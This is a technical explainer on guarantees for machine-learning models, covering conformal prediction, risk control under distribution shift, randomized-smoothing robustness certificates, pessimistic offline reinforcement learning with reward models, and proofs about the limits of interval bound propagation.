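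The proof assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that reordering the calibration and test examples would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this assumption. The score of the new input's correct answer joins the 99 calibration scores, making 100 in total. By exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, assuming no ties. The output contains the correct answer exactly when this score is at or below the threshold, which means it ranks among the lowest 90. The probability of this is 90/100.

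In general, coverage is k/(n + 1). Rounding up adds less than 1 to k, so coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). For 99 scores, that range is 90% to 91%, and coverage here is exactly 90% because k needed no rounding. Tied scores can raise coverage but not lower it.

The proof doesn't depend on how the model works, so coverage holds even for a terrible model, though the prediction sets may then be useless. If the scores are random noise, each set contains a random selection of about 90% of all the labels.

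The method also works for numerical predictions. A developer can train a model to estimate the 5th and 95th percentiles of tomorrow's temperature, for example. The score is the distance from the true temperature to the nearest end of this range, counted as negative if the temperature falls inside. The threshold sets how far to widen or narrow every range. Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng use a similar threshold in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) to choose which claims in a language model's answer to keep.

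Like simple counting, conformal prediction needs many examples to guarantee a low error rate. If α is below 1/(n + 1), k is larger than n, so no calibration score can serve as the threshold and the method has to output every possible answer. An informative guarantee of at most one error in a million therefore needs at least 999,999 calibration examples.

The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. Long-run coverage with any particular set may be higher or lower, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points for 99 examples. Angelopoulos and Bates find that coverage is typically between 88% and 92% with 1,000 examples, and they consider that number of examples enough for most purposes. Nearly half of all calibration sets still give less than 90%.

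Coverage is also an average over inputs, and in general no method can guarantee it for each individual input without making the prediction sets uninformative. Developers can guarantee it for groups they specify in advance, such as age ranges, by calibrating each group separately, which requires calibration examples from every group. They can also group examples by correct answer, so that a diagnostic tool covers 95% of patients with cancer and 95% of those without it.

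### Conformal risk control

A set of answers either contains the truth or doesn't, but many errors come in degrees. A program that marks tumors in medical images might miss 2% of a tumor's pixels or 60%. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends conformal prediction to any loss that has a maximum B and never rises as the output becomes more cautious. Raising a setting λ makes the output more cautious, so the tumor program marks more pixels and misses fewer.

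Ideally, the user would choose the lowest λ at which the average loss over the calibration examples and the new example is at most α. The new loss is unknown, so the method replaces it with B and chooses the lowest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With 99 examples, a maximum loss of 1 and a target of 10%, the calibration losses can add up to at most 9. If every loss is either 0 or 1, at most nine of the 99 scores can be above the threshold. The threshold is then the 90th smallest score again, so split conformal prediction is a special case.

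To prove the guarantee, let λ′ be the setting the user would have chosen if they had known the new loss. The true loss is at most B, so the method's choice is at least as cautious as λ′, and its loss on the new example is no higher than at λ′. By exchangeability, the new example is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 examples, so its expected loss at λ′ is the average loss over all of them, which is at most α.

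The bound is fairly tight, because the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n + 1) when the examples are independent and their losses rarely jump at any particular λ. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, using 1,000 images for calibration and 781 for testing. With a target of 10%, the program missed an average of 9.87% of polyp pixels over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

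If the loss can rise as the program becomes more cautious, the guarantee can fail completely, with an expected loss arbitrarily close to B. One such loss is the share of marked pixels that are healthy, which can go up or down as the program marks more. A simple way to restore the guarantee is to replace each loss with the largest loss at the same λ or any higher one, but this can force a very cautious choice if the loss is high at high λ. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof needs only a form of stability, which roughly means that leaving out one example has little effect on the result. Some procedures are stable even when the loss is not monotone.

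*Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (Overman, Vallon and Bayati, 2024) applies the method to models that the user can query but not retrain. Suppose a model's prediction should never rise when a certain input rises. A tester checks this at random points, and the loss is 0 if some value within a band around the prediction would pass the check. Risk control widens the band until the expected failure rate is at most α.

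Their theorem states something stronger, that with probability at least 1 − α over the calibration data, the band contains a function that is at most α away from having the property. The proof doesn't support this, because it uses a bound on the failure rate averaged over calibration sets as if it held for nearly every set. By Markov's inequality, an average of α only ensures that the failure rate is below √α for at least a fraction 1 − √α of calibration sets. If α is 1%, there is at least a 90% probability that fewer than 10% of checks fail.

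### When the data change

All these guarantees can fail when new cases differ systematically from the calibration data. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a tool that diagnoses diseases from MRI scans. Its developers calibrate it on equal numbers of infants and adults, but only 5% of its actual patients are infants. If the tool covers 99% of infants and 81% of adults, its coverage is 90% on the calibration mix but 0.05 × 99% + 0.95 × 81% = 81.9% in use.

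This is a *covariate shift*, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relationship between inputs and correct answers does not. The correction weights each calibration score by its input's new frequency divided by its old one, so infants get a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and adults get 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. The threshold then depends mostly on the adults and rises enough to bring coverage back to at least 90%. Because the weights are unequal, 1,000 scans are equivalent to only about 550 unweighted ones by the usual formula.

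The proof assumes that developers know these ratios exactly. They could count infants and adults, but for inputs such as images they have to estimate how much more common each one has become. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) lists this estimate among the method's requirements.

Other shifts can also change the relationship between inputs and answers. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that the guarantee weakens by at most ρ if no event's probability changes by more than ρ. A shift of 5 percentage points lowers guaranteed coverage from 90% to 85%, which may be tolerable. But the same shift raises the guaranteed limit on the error rate from 0.1% to 5.1%, so the result helps little with rare failures. Developers also rarely know ρ for data they have not seen.

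When data drift over time, developers can give recent examples more weight. Angelopoulos and Bates did this for temperature forecasts by calibrating on a moving window of recent errors. Coverage recovered quickly after a sudden change in the data, while calibrating on the full history gave worse results. They could not prove a coverage bound because they had no way to measure the drift.

Sometimes developers have examples of the new inputs but no correct answers for them. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) uses the model's own guesses as labels for calibration, and makes these guesses more random where the model is unsure. In tests on image classification, this reduced the loss of coverage but produced larger prediction sets.

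Using a guarantee can change the data it applies to. For example, robots that keep a wider safety margin because of a conformal bound on their prediction errors move differently, so the errors may no longer follow the distribution used to compute the bound. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accounts for this with a correction from work on adversarial attacks.

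### Randomized smoothing

Weighting cannot protect against an attacker who looks for the most harmful change to each input. Randomized smoothing can, within a limited distance. It turns any classifier f into a *smoothed classifier*, which returns the answer that f gives most often to noisy copies of the input. The noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped), with standard deviation σ for every input value. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the top class gets a share of at least p of the votes, with p above ½, no change shorter than

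R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, whereas the perturbation radius ε in interval bound propagation limits each entry separately.

To derive R, suppose an attacker moves the input from x to x + δ. The noise is now centered on x + δ, so points further in the direction of δ become more likely and points further back become less likely. We know nothing about f except p, so we have to consider the classifier with that p whose top class would lose the most votes. By an argument like the Neyman-Pearson lemma, this classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. It returns the top class everywhere behind the boundary and another class everywhere beyond it.

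Along the direction of δ, the noise is a one-dimensional bell curve with standard deviation σ. For the top class to have a share p of the votes at x, the boundary must be a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) ahead of x. The attack moves the center of the noise toward the boundary by the length of δ, written |δ|, which reduces the top class's share to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ).

The class keeps its majority as long as this is above ½. Since Φ(0) = ½, that means |δ| must be less than σΦ⁻¹(p), which is the formula for R.

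With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64. A change of length 0.3 leaves the top class with at least 75% of the votes. The value of p alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because a classifier with the flat boundary changes its answer just beyond R.

Nobody can compute the vote share of a large network exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class and 100,000 new ones to count its votes, then set p to the Clopper-Pearson lower bound on that class's vote share at 99.9% confidence. If p is ½ or less, the procedure abstains.

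In these 2019 tests, certifying one image from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, took 110 seconds. Predicting without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

Certifying a large radius takes many samples even when every vote agrees, because it requires proof that f rarely gives any other answer. If all n votes are for the same class, the lower bound on p is 0.001^(1/n), so the largest radius that can be certified is 1.5σ with 100 votes, 2.5σ with 1,000, 3.8σ with 100,000 and 4.3σ with a million.

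Developers can increase the radius by adding more noise, but noise also makes the images harder to recognize, even for a network trained on noisy ones. Cohen and colleagues chose the best noise level for each radius:

| Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

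A radius of 1.0 is small. It allows an attacker to change one pixel from black to white, or 1,000 pixels by 8 of the 255 brightness levels. Proofs also show that, for high-dimensional inputs, smoothing can give only limited guarantees against attacks that change every pixel slightly. But in 2019 smoothing was the only certified method practical for full-size ImageNet pictures, because it makes no assumptions about the network. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still described it as the state of the art for the same reason, with each certificate typically requiring tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy samples.

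Using fewer samples weakens the certificate. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) used 200 samples per certificate, and the share of inputs that withstood actual attacks was up to 30 percentage points higher than the share it could certify. The paper attributes the gap to the conservative Clopper-Pearson bound, but weak attacks would also produce a gap, and these attacks targeted a substitute model.

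*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) made certification nearly ten times faster by calculating the effect of the noise on a linear approximation of the network around each input. A vote share calculated this way could be too high, which would make the certified radius too large, whereas a Clopper-Pearson bound on actual votes is valid for any network.

### Conformal sets with network bounds

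Small attacks also reduce the coverage of conformal sets. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* restores it with bounds from CROWN and α-CROWN. For each possible answer, a verifier computes a lower bound on the score over all inputs within the attack radius of the received input. The method includes the answer if this bound is at or below the ordinary conformal threshold. The original input is within that radius, so the bound for the correct answer is never higher than its score on the original input. That score was at or below the threshold with probability at least 90%, so coverage under attack is also at least 90%.

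A second version does the extra work during calibration. It replaces each calibration score with an upper bound on the worst score an attacker could cause, which raises the threshold. The worst-case scores of the calibration and test examples are exchangeable, so the usual proof applies to them. Any actual attack produces a score no higher than the worst case, so the guarantee also holds under attack. New inputs then need no verification, but changing the attack radius requires recalibration.

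The researchers compared both versions with RSCP+, an earlier method based on smoothing, using a coverage target of 90% and attacks of length 0.02 or 0.03. The table shows the average number of answers in a set, with coverage under attack in brackets.

| Method | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | TinyImageNet (200 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 1.7 (87.8%) | 6.7 (89.0%) | 38.2 (88.6%) |
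| RSCP+ | 10 (100%) | 100 (100%) | 200 (100%) |
| RSCP+ with adjusted scores | 8.4 (98.3%) | 26.4 (92.5%) | 90.6 (93.1%) |
| Verification of new inputs | 4.5 (98.6%) | 22.5 (97.1%) | 72.5 (95.8%) |
| Verification during calibration | 5.0 (99.5%) | 23.7 (98.3%) | 77.8 (96.5%) |

Plain RSCP+ achieved perfect coverage only by returning every possible label, which made its prediction sets uninformative. The verified sets were much smaller, but still about 1.9 to 3.5 times the size of ordinary sets, which had missed the coverage target by only one or two percentage points. Coverage for the verified sets was as high as 99.5% against a target of 90% because the method is conservative.

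The benefit was clearer when networks predicted the total reward of simulated agents. Under the strongest attack, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell to 74.5% in one environment. Verifying new inputs raised it to 98.5% but made the intervals about 1.7 times as long.

Combining the two approaches brings back the problem of scale. The image classifiers had only four to six layers, and the TinyImageNet model classified 30% of test images correctly. Bounding the outputs took about 0.5 seconds per image for CIFAR-10 and 7.2 seconds for CIFAR-100, compared with 0.09 seconds for computing smoothed scores. For large networks, exact verification would take too long and faster bounds would be too loose. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* therefore uses smoothing instead, and produces smaller prediction sets with fewer runs of the model than the best earlier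 smoothing method.

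## Why a learner with fixed data should act on its lower bound

The sampling bounds so far apply to existing models, but a learner can also use such bounds to choose between actions when its only evidence is a record of past decisions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner acts, observes the result and tries again, whereas in *offline* reinforcement learning it has only a fixed dataset. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, Jiang and Xie (2025) give medical treatment, online education and product recommendation as typical uses. These environments all include people, so accurate simulators are hard to build and experiments can do harm.

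The *state* is the situation the learner faces, such as a patient's test results, and an *action* is something it can do, such as prescribing a drug. Each action produces a reward and leads to a new state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and its *value* is the average total reward it earns. Each record in the dataset lists a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The learner aims to find a policy with a high value, although some actions may appear in few or no records.

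### How maximizing selects overestimates

Suppose 100 actions are all worth exactly 0, and the learner has one noisy measurement of each, with a standard deviation of 1. Each measurement is unbiased, but the highest of the 100 averages about 2.5. A learner that picks the action with the highest measurement therefore overestimates its value by about 2.5 on average. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this a spurious correlation. The choice of action and the errors in the estimates depend on the same data, so the learner tends to choose actions whose values it has overestimated.

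More data may not help if it covers the wrong actions. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. One action is worth 1 and another is worth 0, and each trial has noise of standard deviation 1. The dataset contains any number of trials of the good action but only one of the bad action. However large the dataset becomes, the result of that single trial exceeds 1 about 16% of the time, and a learner that chooses the action with the highest average then picks the bad one.

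The problem is worse when decisions involve several steps. The estimated value of a state includes the highest estimated value among the states that can follow it, so an overestimate of a later state also raises the estimates for the states that lead to it.

### Lower confidence bounds

The remedy is to rank actions by how good they are at least likely to be. For rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality says that the average of n independent trials is within

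b = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

of the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose the first of two actions has an average reward of 0.70 from 10,000 trials, and the second has 0.90 from 4 trials. At 95% confidence, b is 0.014 for the first action and 0.68 for the second. Their lower bounds are about 0.69 and 0.22, so a pessimistic learner takes the first action, while a learner that compares averages takes the second.

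The second action may really be worth 0.90, in which case acting on the lower bound loses 0.20 on every decision. But if the second action's average had stayed at 0.90 over 41 trials, its lower bound would have been higher than the first action's, and the learner would have chosen it.

A short argument limits the loss. Write μ for an action's true mean, m for its measured average and b for its penalty, and suppose every μ lies within b of m. If c is the action with the highest lower bound and a* is the best action, then

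μ(c) ≥ m(c) − b(c) ≥ m(a*) − b(a*) ≥ μ(a*) − 2b(a*).

The first and last steps use the confidence intervals, and the middle step uses the decision rule. The loss is therefore at most twice the penalty on the best action, regardless of the penalties on the other actions. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, describe this inequality as folklore.

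In the example, if the first action is the best, the loss is at most 0.027. If the second is the best, the inequality allows a loss of 1.36, which says nothing because rewards only go up to 1. (Both intervals have to hold at once, which the calculation guarantees with 90% probability. Raising that to 95% lowers the bounds slightly, to 0.685 and 0.16, and doesn't change the choice.)

### Pessimistic value iteration

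Jin and colleagues extend the rule to decisions in H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Their algorithm, *pessimistic value iteration*, works backward from the last step. It sets the value after step H to 0, and at each earlier step h it does the following:

1. For every state s and action a, estimate from the data the reward plus the average value V̂ of the next state.
2. Subtract a penalty Γ(s, a) that is large where data are scarce, and replace a negative result with 0. Call the result Q̂(s, a).
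3. In each state, choose the action with the highest Q̂, and use that number as V̂(s).

The penalties must be large enough that, with probability at least 1 − ξ, every estimate in step 1 is within Γ of what the learner would compute if it knew the true rewards and transition probabilities. For a finite number of states and actions, *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) uses a penalty of CH ln(HSA/δ)/√n. Here n is the number of times the action appears in that state at that step, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, δ is the allowed probability of failure, and C is a constant.

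The central theorem is that the learned policy's loss against the best policy is at most twice the total penalty that the best policy meets, on average, along its own path. To prove it, suppose all the penalties are large enough, and let T(s, a) be the true reward plus the true average of V̂ at the next state. The estimate of T is off by at most Γ, so subtracting Γ gives a number between T − 2Γ and T. Replacing negative numbers with 0 keeps it in this range because T is never negative. Hence

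T(s, a) − 2Γ(s, a) ≤ Q̂(s, a) ≤ T(s, a).

The right-hand inequality implies, by backward induction, that V̂ never exceeds the learned policy's true value. Both are 0 after the last step. If the claim holds at step h + 1, then at step h, V̂(s) is at most the true reward plus the average of V̂ at the next state. This is at most the true reward plus the average of the policy's true value at the next state, which equals the policy's true value at s.

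The left-hand inequality shows that V̂ isn't far below the value V* of the best policy. Let a* be that policy's action in state s. The learner chose the action with the highest Q̂, so V̂(s) is at least Q̂(s, a*), and therefore

V*(s) − V̂(s) ≤ 2Γ(s, a*) + average of [V*(s′) − V̂(s′)],

where s′ is the next state when the learner takes a*. The same inequality applies at s′, and so on to the last step, where the remaining difference is 0. Adding everything up gives

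V* − V̂ ≤ 2 × (expected sum of Γ along the best policy's path).

Since the learned policy earns at least V̂, its loss is at most twice the total penalty that the best policy meets. For example, if the best policy meets penalties of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 over three steps, the loss is at most 2 × 0.08 = 0.16, however large the penalties are elsewhere.

### Why data coverage of one good policy is enough

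Earlier theory generally assumed that the data covered every state and action, or every policy the learner might consider, which few real datasets do. The proof above requires good *data coverage* only along the best policy's path, and the learner doesn't have to know which path that is. The proof also doesn't depend on the comparison policy being the best one, so the same bound holds against any policy. If the data omit the best policy but cover a decent one, the learner does nearly as well as the decent one.

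Chen and colleagues measure data coverage by the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often the best policy visits them and how often the data contain them. When there is only one decision to make, this ratio, C, is 1 divided by the share of the records that contain the best action. For N records, A actions and noise of standard deviation 1, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the pessimistic choice loses at most

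4√(C ln(4A/δ)/N),

provided N is at least 8C ln(2/δ). Suppose the best of 100 actions appears in one record in 20, so C is 20. With a million records and δ at 5%, the loss is at most 0.054. With 10,000 actions instead of 100, the bound rises only to 0.066, because the number of actions enters through a logarithm.

The learned policy can make much better decisions than the people who produced the data. If doctors mostly prescribed a poor treatment but prescribed the best one often enough to measure its effect, the learner can identify it. The best sequence of decisions also doesn't have to appear in any single record. Jiang and Xie consider an environment with one state and two actions, where the data come from choosing actions at random. Over 20 steps, only about one record in a million would contain a particular sequence of actions, so methods that reweight whole sequences need exponentially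 more data as sequences get longer. But about half of the records contain the right action at any given step, and a method that estimates values step by step can combine information from different records. This works only if the state includes everything that affects what happens next.

When there are too many states to count visits, Jin and colleagues describe each state and action by d numerical features and assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in them. The penalty is large for combinations of features that are rare in the data. With K recorded sequences of H steps that cover the best policy well, the loss is at most of order d^(3/2)H²/√K, ignoring logarithmic factors. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) warns that applying such bounds to arbitrary features from a deep network breaks the linearity assumption and can give false confidence.

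The intervals also account only for sampling noise. Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that recorded choices often depend on unrecorded causes of the outcome. Suppose surgeons operate mainly on patients who look strong, and the records don't mention strength. Surgery will look better than it is, and a million records will produce a narrow interval around the wrong number.

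### Worst-case reward sets

So far the learner has observed rewards directly. Developers of language models often have to estimate the reward by training a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The scores contain errors, so this training also favors answers whose scores are too high.

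A pessimistic version keeps a confidence set R of reward functions that fit the comparisons reasonably well, and chooses the policy whose worst-case average reward over R is highest. But comparisons depend only on differences in reward between answers. Subtracting the same number from every reward, however large, changes no comparison, so the worst reward of any single answer has no lower limit. The learner can avoid this by measuring each policy's improvement over a reference policy, such as the original language model.

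Let g(π) be the true improvement of policy π, and let w(π) be the difference between its highest and lowest improvement over R. If R contains the true reward function, the chosen policy c satisfies

g(c) ≥ worst case of c ≥ worst case of π ≥ g(π) − w(π)

for every policy π. This is the earlier argument again, with w in place of 2b. Taking π to be the reference policy, for which g and w are both 0, shows that c is at least as good as the original model.

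A learner can guarantee a larger improvement by considering all the reward functions in R together than by computing a separate lower bound for each answer. Suppose R contains two reward functions. Under one, answer A improves on the reference by 1 and answer B by 0, and under the other these values are swapped. Each answer alone has a worst-case improvement of 0, but a policy that gives each answer half the time improves by 0.5 under both functions. Separate lower bounds lose the relation between the two answers' rewards, much as interval arithmetic loses the relation between x and −x.

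Taking the worst case over a set is often the same as subtracting a penalty. If each action's reward can lie anywhere within b of its estimate, independently of the others, its worst case is the estimate minus b. Chen and colleagues give a similar result for uncertain transition probabilities. For one measure of distance between distributions, the worst average value over all models near the estimated one equals the estimated average minus a multiple of the standard deviation, both computed after capping the highest values at a suitable level.

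The usual penalty for leaving the original model also has this form. Developers commonly maximize

(average of r̂ under π) − β KL(π‖π₀),

where r̂ is the reward model's score, π₀ is the original model and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL(π‖π₀), the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, is the average of ln(π/π₀) over answers drawn from π, and it grows as π moves away from π₀. Let e be the amount by which r̂ overrates each answer, and allow every error function e for which the average of exp(e/β) over the original model's answers is at most 1. Since the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms,

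(average of e under π)/β − KL(π‖π₀) ≤ ln(average of exp(e/β) under π₀) ≤ 0.

The average overestimate under π is therefore at most β KL(π‖π₀). The error function e = β ln(π/π₀) satisfies the condition and reaches this limit, so the penalized score is exactly the worst average reward over the set.

This uncertainty set allows larger errors on answers that the original model rarely gives. An answer that the model gives with probability p can be overrated by at most β ln(1/p). If β is 0.1, the limit is 0.23 for an answer given one time in ten and 1.38 for one given one time in a million.

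The KL penalty depends only on the original model, not on people's ratings. If people have rated a certain kind of rare answer thousands of times, a confidence set based on their ratings would allow only small errors there, but the KL penalty stays as large as before. The penalty is also small for common answers, even if the ratings provide little information about them. The two approaches agree best when the rated answers came from the original model, because its rare answers then have few ratings. Developers usually choose the penalty's weight, β, by trial and error, so, as with other hand-tuned penalties, nothing ensures that the corresponding set of reward functions contains the true one.

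### Is pessimism optimal?

Jin and colleagues say that pessimism is "not only provably efficient but also minimax optimal". Xiao and colleagues, who study the case of a single decision with k actions, prove that optimism is minimax optimal too. They consider every rule that chooses the action with the highest

m + α/√n,

where m is the action's average reward over n trials. A negative α gives a pessimistic rule, 0 gives the plain average and a positive α gives an optimistic rule. For any α within the usual confidence width, the expected loss is at most 12√(ln(k/δ)/n_min), where n_min is the number of trials of the least-tried action and δ is a small number set by n_min and k. They also prove that every algorithm must lose at least a constant times 1/√n_min on some problem. Up to a logarithmic factor, all these rules therefore have the same worst case.

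The worst case depends on the action with the fewest trials. In the example where the first action has 10,000 trials and the second has 4, the second may be much better or much worse than the first. A pessimist may therefore miss a much better action, and an optimist may choose a much worse one. No rule avoids both risks, because four trials are too few to show which action is better.

Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule comes close to the best achievable result on every individual problem, as good algorithms do when they can explore. For any rule, there is a problem on which its loss is arbitrarily many times that of another minimax-optimal rule. This has limited practical importance, because the theorem concerns a ratio, and both losses shrink toward zero in the proof. With 100 trials of each action, the proof compares rules on a problem where one action is worth 1 and the other 0. A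 learner that picks the action with the higher average chooses wrongly less than once in a trillion times. A rule biased toward the right action does so even less often, which makes the ratio enormous although both error rates are negligible.

Pessimism does best when the criterion accounts for how informative the data are about the best action. Xiao and colleagues divide the loss by the error that a good estimator, told which action is best, would make in predicting that action's value. For the pessimistic rule, this ratio never exceeds a constant times the square root of the logarithm of the number of trials. For the plain average and the optimistic rule, it can grow faster than any such bound. In Chen and colleagues' example, with 10,000 trials of the good action and one of the bad action, the plain average has an expected loss of about 0.16, while the good action's value is known to within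 about 0.01, so the ratio is about 16. With a million trials of the good action, it is about 160.

Jin and colleagues' lower bound also divides the loss by the uncertainty along the best policy's path, so their theorem is compatible with Xiao and colleagues', though the two address different questions. The weighted criterion requires a small loss only when the data contain a lot of information about the best action, so it is a sensible standard if the people who collected the data often chose well. If they mostly tried bad actions, optimism can do better. In simulations with 100 actions, Xiao and colleagues found that pessimism did best when the data contained many trials of the best or tenth-best action, and optimism did best when the data contained very few trials of the top actions and many of the rest.

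Even data collected without skill tend to favor pessimism when there are many actions. Suppose five of ten actions, chosen at random, have many trials and the other five have one each. Xiao and colleagues show that pessimism has the smaller upper bound on loss unless the five well-tried actions are the five worst, a 1-in-252 chance. With two actions, pessimism has the smaller bound half the time. Their simulations of actual losses showed the same pattern.

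A developer may also care more about what the chosen action will deliver than about how much it loses relative to an unknown best action. In the two-action example, the pessimistic choice guarantees about 0.69 at the stated confidence, while the alternative guarantees only 0.22. The action with the highest guarantee is by definition the one with the highest lower bound, so the minimax tie doesn't affect this reason for pessimism.

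### Why optimism suits a learner that can explore

A learner that can collect more data usually adds the confidence width to the average instead of subtracting it. Steier describes the difference in terms of data coverage, which an offline learner gets from whoever made the dataset and an online learner creates by exploring.

In the two-action example, the upper bounds are 0.71 for the first action and 1 for the second (the formula gives 1.58, but rewards cannot exceed 1). An optimistic learner tries the second action. If it is good, the learner has found a better action. If it is worth only 0.30 and every new trial gives exactly that, its upper bound falls below 0.71 after 17 more trials. The learner then returns to the first action, having lost about 7 units of reward in total.

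Offline, the same choice becomes a policy that nobody corrects, so it loses 0.40 on every decision. A pessimistic learner that could explore would keep choosing the first action and collect no new data about the second, so it would never find out if the second were really worth 0.90. Optimism is therefore the better rule when each trial loses little and the learner can recover from it. If one of those 17 trials could cause irreversible harm, exploring might lose far more than 7 units, and the argument for optimism no longer holds, even though the learner could in principle collect more data.

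## Proofs of what these bounds cannot do

If an action is too dangerous to try and never appears in the data, no algorithm can work out its value, because the data don't contain the information. Other limits are computational: a network's weights fully determine its outputs, but finding the worst one may take too long. Sometimes a method fails only because its bound is too loose, and another method finds the answer quickly. A developer can replace a loose bound or choose a network that is easier to check, but can make up for missing information only with new data or new assumptions.

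### Three points that intervals cannot fully verify

Suppose we want a network f that is positive near 0 on a line and negative near −2 and 2. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a perfect classifier would be robust at each point for every radius below 1. The function 1 − |x| achieves this, and a network can compute it as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Its true minimum on [−r, r] is 1 − r. IBP bounds each ReLU separately by [0, r] and gets a lower bound of 1 − 2r, which is positive only if r is below 0.5.

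Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved that for every ReLU network, whatever its size or shape, there is some radius below 1 at which interval bound propagation (IBP) fails to verify it.

To see why, suppose IBP could verify f at every radius below 1. Then f is positive just inside [−1, 1] and negative just outside, so by continuity it is 0 at both −1 and 1. Suppose also that the network's last step adds two quantities p and q, with p = 3 and q = −3 at one end, and p = 1 and q = −1 at the other. Their midpoints, 2 and −2, also add up to 0. These midpoints lie strictly inside the ranges of p and q, so IBP's intervals still contain them on an input range slightly smaller than [−1, 1]. IBP treats the two values as if they could occur together, so its output interval for some radius below 1 contains 0, and it can't verify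 f at that radius. If p and q don't differ between the two ends, the same argument applies to an earlier step, and an induction over the network's operations covers every case.

This limit belongs to the bound. The linear relaxation described earlier finds that |x| is at most r on [−r, r], so it verifies 1 − |x| at every radius below 1. IBP also comes close if we change the network. It verifies

1 − 100·ReLU(x − 0.99) − 100·ReLU(−x − 0.99)

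at all three points for every radius below 0.995, because both ReLUs are exactly 0 on [−0.99, 0.99]. Steeper slopes get closer to 1 but never reach it.

A stricter limit applies to networks with one hidden layer, though adding layers removes it. Mirman and colleagues consider networks that exactly fit points spaced 2 apart, with labels alternating between 1 and −1. If there are at least 2/α + 5 points (rounded up), or nine for a radius of 0.5, IBP cannot verify any such network at radius α. The function has to change direction at every point, and each change needs ReLUs that stay active at all the points further along. Their slopes cancel in the function itself but add up in interval arithmetic.

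### Networks built to suit intervals

An earlier theorem seems to contradict the three-point result. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proves that, for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance δ above 0, there is a ReLU network that approximates the function and can be bounded tightly by IBP. For every box of inputs in the region, IBP's lower and upper limits on the network's output are within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum on that box.

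The two theorems are compatible because of the tolerance δ. The minimum of 1 − |x| on [−r, r] is 1 − r, so a network with δ = 0.05 is enough to prove a radius of 0.9 but may fail at 0.99. A smaller δ gives a different network that works at 0.99. No single network works at every radius below 1, because the true minimum shrinks toward 0 as r approaches 1 and falls below any fixed δ.

The theorem by Mirman and colleagues can't by itself explain why certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 60% at the time while ordinary accuracy was above 95%, although they present it as an explanation. Researchers measure certified accuracy at one fixed radius, and the theorem only rules out proofs that reach all the way to the boundary between classes.

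Baader and colleagues build their network by cutting the function into horizontal slices of height δ/2. Each slice gets a small network made of "bumps" on a grid. A bump is 1 on one box of the grid and falls to 0 before the next grid points. IBP evaluates a bump exactly if the input box lies entirely inside it or entirely clear of it, and its bounds on a slice's output never extend outside the slice. Errors therefore arise only in slices near the true minimum or maximum. At most two slices are affected at each end, so the error there is at most δ.

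The resulting network can be enormous, mainly because it may need so many bumps. With ten grid steps per input, each side of a box can be any of 55 intervals, so a slice may need up to 55ᵐ bumps for m inputs, which is 3,025 for two inputs and about 10¹⁷⁴ for 100. Each bump takes 10m − 3 ReLUs in this construction. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) gives a simpler construction that takes 4m + 2 and also works for most other activation functions.

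### Rough answers are as hard as exact ones

Wang and colleagues also proved that approximation does not avoid this difficulty in general. Suppose a network's output always lies between 0 and 1, and we want its minimum and maximum. Answering 0.5 for both requires no computation and is never off by more than 0.5. Guaranteeing any smaller error, even 0.49, is NP-hard.

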